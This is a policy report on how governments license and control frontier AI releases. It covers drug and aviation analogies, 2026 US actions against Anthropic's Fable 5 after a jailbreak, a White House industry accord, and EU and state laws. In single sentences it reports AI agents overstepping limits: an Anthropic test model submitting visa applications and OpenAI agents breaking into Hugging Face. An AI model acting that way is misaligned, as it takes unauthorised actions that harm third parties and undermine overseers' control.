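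A licence can also weaken liability if courts treat it as proof that a company was careful enough. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval does not protect makers of brand-name drugs from lawsuits over inadequate warnings. A year earlier, the Court gave much more protection to makers of medical devices that pass the FDA's strictest review. The rule for drugs is the better model for AI, because a developer will often learn of a danger before the agency does. In 2021 Boeing paid about $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge over what it had told the FAA about MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX.

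### What transfers to AI?

Drug trials work because researchers can count what happens to thousands of similar patients. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. If a model refuses all of 3,000 attempts to make it help with an attack, the same calculation gives a failure rate below 0.1%, but criminals who tried a million times might still succeed up to 1,000 times. They would also look for tricks that the testers had not tried, a problem that drug trials do not have.

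While tests of AI safety are immature, the result of licensing depends on who bears the burden of proof. A developer that must prove a powerful model is safe may never be able to sell one, while an agency that must prove a model is dangerous may never be able to refuse a license. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports approval regulation for frontier AI but recommends that governments lay the groundwork before applying it. Meanwhile, an agency could license a model in stages, as regulators do with drug trials, starting with a few hundred vetted customers and widening access as evidence accumulates. Anthropic released Mythos in roughly this way, but by its own decision rather than under a license.

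Drug approvals show the risk of relying on later evidence. The FDA gives some drugs accelerated approval before their benefits are certain, and Downing and colleagues found 2.2 times as many safety problems among these drugs as among others. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that, of 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, 36 later needed safety action and manufacturers withdrew two for safety reasons. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Patients with advanced cancer may reasonably accept that risk, but an AI developer could release several new models during a similar delay.

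A developer can also change an AI model after release by retraining it, connecting it to new tools or loosening its safeguards, and each change may look too small to need a new licence. The Boeing 737 MAX, the 12th derivative of the 737, shows how far a product can move from its original design through a series of amendments. An AI licence would need to list the changes that require a fresh review, and reviewers would have to compare each new version with the last one they tested fully.

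A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours by switching it off, faster than any company can recall a drug. But nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights, so an agency would have to be much surer that a model is safe before allowing its open release.

National licences protect people less when harm crosses borders. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide at the FDA kept it off American pharmacy shelves even while European companies sold it. But if an agency refuses to license an AI model that is good at hacking, criminals can still use a foreign one to attack the same country. Foreign regulators provide a useful check when one agency hesitates, as when China and Europe grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did. They could do this because airlines need permission to fly there, whereas a cyberattack can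 enter a country without a regulator's approval.

### The case against licensing

Licensing favours companies that can afford it. By 1976 the cost of developing a drug had risen to about $24 million, 10 to 20 times its level in the early 1960s. The economist Marc Law summarises a long-standing argument that established firms may seek regulation because it keeps out rivals and raises their profits. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that after the United States made it easier to sell generic drugs from 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The gain to consumers outweighed the weaker incentives to invent new drugs.

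This objection is weaker at the AI frontier, where a newcomer already needs billions of dollars for computing power. It is much stronger for small developers, so a licence should apply only to the most capable models. Regulatory capture may be harder to avoid. The United States has one manufacturer of large airliners, and the aviation regulator came to rely on that company's engineers and judgement. An AI agency would oversee about five leading developers that know far more about their models than it does and offer its staff much better-paid jobs.

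Gieringer proposed replacing compulsory approval with clear warnings, so that patients could choose their own risks. This is a serious alternative when the person who chooses the product bears most of the danger. It does not work for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the victims never chose to use it.

Licensing still delays products, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the models are. In the launch game, a licence that makes both developers test their models prevents 40 in expected harm per model and postpones sales worth 3 to each developer. It is worthwhile unless users lose more than 37 per model by waiting. If the chance of disaster is 0.2% instead of 2%, the licence prevents only 4 in expected harm and stops being worthwhile once users lose more than 1. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had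 unprecedented net benefits, so the losses from waiting can be very large. An agency that applied the same long review to every AI model would do a lot of harm if most of them were safe.

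## How has the US government used its power over AI releases?

In 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another. It also barred Claude from military supply chains after Anthropic insisted on limits to its use. No federal law gives an agency authority over AI models like that of the FDA or the FAA, which approve products under laws that set out what a company must prove and how it can appeal. The administration relied instead on export and procurement laws, and on requests that companies could in theory refuse.

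### The Pentagon objects to Anthropic's limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons did not allow. After talks failed, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

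The label lets the government stop its contractors from using a supplier's products in government work. Hegseth issued it under both a section of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic had to challenge the label in a different court for each law, and the courts disagreed.

| | Title 10 designation | FASCSA designation |
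|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the government's measures | 8 April: leaves the label in place |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |

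Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

The appeals judges in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and they resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because the case involved national security. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the evidence on the Pentagon's side. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had taken the view that its terms of use ruled out one possible military operation.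 The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

The judges also thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory alter it through updates. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that this reasoning could apply much more widely, perhaps to a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills.

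Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because one judge dissented and the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

The Pentagon has a fair point about reliability, since a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will refuse an instruction. But it could have met that need by ending the contract and buying from someone else. The label also restricted which AI model other companies could use in their work for the Pentagon. That probably threatened Anthropic more than losing the contract, which was worth less than 1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has nevertheless fought the label for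 more than eight months.

### A voluntary month of early access

While the lawsuits continued, the administration grew more worried about AI models that could hack. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from its earlier approach. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to set up this procedure:

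1. Officials develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, which spies on electronic communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing will be covered.
3. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with other "trusted partners".
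4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary. The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public would normally have to wait longer. They are a maximum, so a developer could give the government much less time. Officials can examine the model during this period but cannot reject it. Trump added that nobody should read this part of the order as authority for compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

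A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had delayed signing because he did not want to "get in the way" of American leadership in AI.

### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but only Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, was open to the public.

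On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

The order was an export control. Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor, identifies it as an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a specific company that it needs a licence to export a specific product. These notices take effect immediately, without the public consultation that often precedes a new rule. The vendor is not an authoritative source, but its account is consistent with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's later statement that Anthropic would no longer need an export licence.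 American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a trade restriction could apply within Anthropic's own offices.

The government cited national security, but its letter contained no specific reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

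Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 was taken offline. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. The government had at first given the company only verbal evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of anything worse.

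On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

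Anthropic also lists commitments to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff to help test them and computing power for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts legitimate programming more often.

Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to the technology site Noqta. He also wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump had ruled out using his order to create a mandatory approval system.

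OpenAI had an easier time when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI began with a limited preview, so it did not have to take the model away from customers who had started to rely on it.

### The accord of 29 September

In September the administration turned to the companies' internal controls. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main clauses.

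| Clause | What each company promises | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | How much danger should stop a release |
| Internal team | To give a team the job of checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether managers can overrule the team |
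| External auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same controls | Which tests the auditor should use |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Whether the committee can block a model |

The companies also agreed to meet and establish common standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. There is currently no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

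In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", having promised earlier that day never to "stifle" the technology. They point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as a significant step, while Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should put so much faith in self-policing.

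The accord has the same weakness as the chemical industry's reformed Responsible Care programme, because auditors check each company against rules that the company largely writes itself. The auditors could still catch a failure like Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats.

### A task force sets dates

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

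Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will oversee work on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models.

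The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, but the task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates for parts of the accord, as CNA reported.

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
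|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The last item, the board committee, is only an aim, although the committee is the one group in the accord with formal authority over managers. The first item, hiring an auditor, is easy to check. But none of the dates is a deadline for the auditor's first report, and a company could meet all of them without delaying or changing a model.

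### What can the government enforce?

The measures that name the safest-sounding procedures have the least legal force.

| Measure | Can the government compel the company? | Where can the company object? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain label | Yes, through government contracts | Federal courts |
| Export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, with fines and possible prison sentences for violations | Mainly the Commerce Department |
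| Early access under the June order | No | It can decline |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | The government made a request | It can decline |
| Accord and December dates | No | It can decline or withdraw |

A company that broke a specific public promise might face a lawsuit from the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving customers, or from shareholders for misleading them. Most of the accord's promises are probably too vague to support such a lawsuit. It would be easier to show that a company had failed to hire an auditor than that its controls were not "robust".

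The voluntary measures still have some force because the government can also impose compulsory ones. A developer that refuses to give the government early access knows that the Commerce Department can restrict its model after launch. On 30 June, shortly before Anthropic announced the end of the export controls, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly thanked companies that had cooperated with the June order. Developers have good reason to keep cooperating, even though no law requires it.

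### Fast action, weak procedure

The government showed that it can stop a popular model quickly. It acted three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, and the company complied the same day. Courts were far slower. Lin issued her main ruling almost six months after Hegseth's formal designation, a long time in an industry where models may go out of date within a year.

Officials had access to expertise but do not appear to have used it well. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked on Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the British government's AI Security Institute and private testers. Anthropic reports that CAISI later examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. An agency that learns of a possible flaw in a dangerous model's safeguards may be right to stop the model first and investigate afterwards. But this is a better reason for a pause of a few days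 than for one of 18 days, especially if a quick comparison with older models could have shown that the danger was small.

Companies could hardly have predicted the decision, because the government had not announced how serious a jailbreak must be before it would take a model offline. Anthropic believes that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a policy of recalling any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly every new release.

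Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. Officials could adopt such a scale and say in advance what score would lead to a recall, but they would need their own testers to keep developers from underrating flaws in their models.

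Anthropic also had little chance of a timely appeal. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the court review that applies to other federal agency decisions. The company could have tried a constitutional claim, but it negotiated instead and had its model back long before a court was likely to rule. In the Pentagon case it could appeal, but the Washington judges deferred to the government on national security. A company that wants to keep selling will usually find it easier to accept the government's conditions than to prove them unlawful.

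Whether the government treated developers equally is harder to judge. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though, in Anthropic's tests, it could do everything that had caused alarm in Fable 5. As in the launch game, restricting only one developer can send its customers to a rival without removing the danger. But Anthropic itself described Mythos 5, Fable 5's twin, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is a reason to treat a jailbreak of Fable 5 more seriously. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not its only target.

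There is no direct evidence that politics caused the shutdown, but the Pentagon dispute makes favouritism easier to suspect. The administration had portrayed Anthropic as ideologically motivated, and Lin found that officials had illegally retaliated against it. However, the June order came from the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon. The Washington judges also rejected the claim of retaliation, and neither ruling concerned Fable 5. A published standard and written reasons would have made the suspicion much easier to test.

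### Is this soft nationalisation?

The argument that soft nationalisation is under way depends on The Cairo Review's test of who controls access to models and their use. By that test, the government gained a good deal of power in 2026. The head of a spy agency decides which models count as covered, and officials help choose the first customers. Anthropic has promised the government staff and computing power, and the country's intelligence chief now chairs the body that supervises the accord.

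Much of this happened through private conversations. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein called their analysis of the June order and its background "AI Governance by Phone Call". Informal control is hard for outsiders to measure. It is also easy for officials to extend, because once one company grants a favour, officials can come to expect it from the next company.

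The opposing evidence is also substantial. Private investors still own the developers and keep the profits, and no official directs their research. Trump ruled out licensing in June and rejected guardrails in September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government also left six companies to hire their own auditors, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to run the industry.

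"Soft nationalisation" therefore describes the June shutdown better than the accord. The government can tightly control one model for a few weeks, but it doesn't yet have steady control over the industry. Shares in the developers would give it more lasting influence.

More state control also does not necessarily mean more restraint. The administration that took Fable 5 offline because it thought the safeguards were too weak also punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use. A developer under full government control might have been slower to sell Fable 5 to the public but more willing to let the armed forces use it without limits.

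### The case against government gatekeeping

This double role is a serious objection to giving the government authority over releases, because it is also a customer with its own plans for the product. In October, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that companies cannot keep their safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. They also accused the Pentagon of making its decision before finding reasons for it, since Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally issued it.

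Gatekeeping can also keep useful tools from the people who defend computer systems. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws before criminals found them. They lost access for two weeks or more, while criminals could still use every other model on the market. The government did not publish anything comparing this loss with the harm the shutdown prevented.

A shutdown may also make companies less willing to report problems. The report by Amazon's researchers hurt a company that Amazon had invested in. The next company to find a jailbreak might tell only the developer, and not the government. Michael's reporting system may not reassure that company, because he is a senior official in a department that is still fighting Anthropic in court. An independent body could collect the reports instead, as NASA does with pilots' reports.

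Foreign customers have their own reason to worry, because the June order excluded them by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. A European hospital or bank that depends on an American model now has to plan for losing it overnight, and may prefer a less capable model that it can run on its own computers. If enough customers switched, the United States would have less influence over how people abroad use AI.

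Most of these objections apply more strongly to improvised control than to a licensing law. Anthropic, the target of both interventions, still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress could require officials to publish their criteria, apply them to every comparable model, give written reasons within days and answer to a fast, expert appeal panel. The conflict of interest would be harder to remove, because the president commands the armed forces that want to use the models and can dismiss the head of the agency that would license them.

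## What do binding AI laws in Europe and the US states add?

When the US government took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic had no published standard to check its model against and little prospect of a quick appeal. The European Union's AI law names the authority in charge, lists its powers and caps its fines. California's and New York's laws for frontier developers mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing.

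### What Europe requires of a developer

The EU AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of work, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model as having systemic risk, so a developer that stays below the threshold by training more efficiently may still face the added duties.

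The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists duties that began on 2 August 2025. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. A developer whose model has systemic risk must also notify the Commission. RGPD's *Article 55* requires that developer to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks from the model's development, sale and use, and report serious incidents.

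The Act does not define how much risk is acceptable, but a code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to decide. Following the code is voluntary, but under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

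Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, sets in advance the level of risk it will accept, and promises not to proceed with a model that exceeds that level. It sends the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

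Developers therefore still set their own thresholds, as OpenAI did for Astra, but a public authority receives their reasoning and can challenge it. A developer that weakens its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, must send the new version to the AI Office.

### How the Commission can withdraw a model

The Commission's power to demand changes to a model, or its withdrawal, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. A case could run as follows:

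1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents.
2. It evaluates the model, and can appoint independent experts to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that it can demand technical access to the model, including source code.
3. It may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can make such an offer binding and close the case.
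4. Otherwise, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission request safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but withdrawing a model needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". This lets the Commission act quickly, but leaves developers unsure when it might use its most drastic measure.

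Under the EU AI Act, a developer can sell a new model without prior approval, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug. The Commission needs a reason to intervene. It can withdraw a model only from the European market, so the developer could keep using the model elsewhere.

The Commission can back up its requests with a fine. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum as 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the cap depends on the previous year's turnover, it lags behind the revenue of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion implies a maximum of about $138 million in 2026, less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter. In 2027 the maximum will rise to at least $1 billion, because Anthropic earned $33 billion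 in the first nine months of 2026. A company with European offices and customers has other reasons to comply, but the fine alone was a weak deterrent in the year the power took effect.

### California and New York choose disclosure

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states while the country had no comprehensive federal law.

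California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* notes that they must also implement the framework, so failing to follow it can violate state law. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

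Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They also send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to CalMatters' digest of the law. This gives a public body some information about models that have not reached customers.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Some kinds of incident now must be reported only if they cause actual harm, so California may not hear about some near misses. For example, OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar attack might not meet the definition of a reportable loss of control.

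At OpenAI's average revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a $1 million penalty equals about 13 minutes of sales. The law's force probably comes more from publicity and the risk that a false statement leads to other lawsuits.

SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

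Legislators in New York and Illinois have followed with the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the legislature's ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Federal pressure can stop a state law without overriding it, as happened in Utah. Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

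The table compares the laws with the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives. Of the three laws already passed, only the European one lets a regulator halt deployment.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Models presumed high-impact above 10²⁵ operations, or designated | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, much as in California | Developers training models above 10²⁶ operations |
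| What must the developer publish? | A summary of training content; the safety framework goes to the AI Office under the code | Safety framework and transparency reports | Safety framework and transparency reports | A transparency report for each new model |
| Incident reports? | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, normally within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, to a new under secretary of commerce |
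| Independent audit? | Outside tests under the code, with exceptions | No | No | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Can a regulator stop a model? | Yes, within the EU | No | No | Yes, in an emergency |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| Start | Duties August 2025, full enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not passed |

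### Who would pay the auditor?

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which would assess each company continually. BillTrack50 summarises their task as checking that a company's framework adequately reduces catastrophic risks.

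That is harder to answer than whether the company followed its own framework. To answer both questions, an auditor would need to read the framework, inspect test records, interview staff and repeat some of the tests. The auditor might find that a company had run every test it promised but set its threshold for danger too high. Under the White House accord, by contrast, an auditor assesses only the company's own controls.

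Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, and an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting for 2000. Congress responded by restricting the consulting that auditors can sell to clients and creating a public board to inspect auditors, but companies continued to pay for their own audits.

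The conflict would be worse in frontier AI because auditors would have so few clients. If an auditor's only clients were two of the five leading developers, each paying the same fee, losing one would halve its income.

Licensing helps because an auditor that approves a bad framework could lose the right to work for any developer. But this works only if the under secretary checks some of the auditor's work, since a lenient report looks much like an accurate report on a careful company. A safer design would have the regulator assign auditors and pay them from a common fund that all large developers pay into, so that no developer could reward or dismiss its own auditor.

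California's legislature has also considered regulating auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 required AI auditors to register with the state, while SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

Governments can also do the checking themselves. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint its own experts, and a draft that US senators discussed in September 2026 would have let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This removes the financial tie to the developer, but it works only if the government can recruit skilled testers and does not itself want the model released.

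### What effect have the laws had?

Nobody has yet measured whether these laws make AI safer. By December 2026, California's law had applied for eleven months and the Commission had held its full powers for four, too short a time to learn much from accident records. OpenAI and Anthropic did not attribute any of their 2026 pauses to either law.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the regulator. The case shows that a European regulator will interrupt a popular AI service and that the developer may change the service to restore access. However, the regulator acted under data protection law, not the AI Act. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold some models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, mainly over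 its use of personal data for training. Delays in Europe are therefore poor evidence about the AI Act unless the developer gives a reason.

The costs are also uncertain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, 131 of which were enacted in 2025. It is therefore of almost no use for estimating what SB 53 costs the few companies that law covers.

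Those companies already publish safety frameworks, so disclosure probably adds little to their costs. The European rules could cost more, because a developer may have to run further tests or change a model for one market. Commercial deployment has survived under both laws, and Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly while they were in force.

### Bills that did not pass

Congress considered stronger measures in 2026 and passed none of them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have met that standard, because older models could do the same things. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, the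 day its sponsors introduced it.

In September the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a separate bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable care. Negotiators also discussed involving the federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. That would have given companies a chance to contest the decision, which Anthropic did not have in June. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

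That same day Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had complained that the bipartisan draft relied too heavily on companies reporting incidents after they happened.

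Two weeks earlier, Republican Senator Rand Paul had blocked a bill from fellow Republican John Kennedy in the same way. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy wanted every advanced model sold in the United States to have an emergency off switch controlled by the company. Paul worried that such a broad rule would reach medical software and search engines. One senator can defeat a request for unanimous consent, so neither episode shows how a majority would have voted.

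### Could federal law override the states?

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order in December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. It also cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws.

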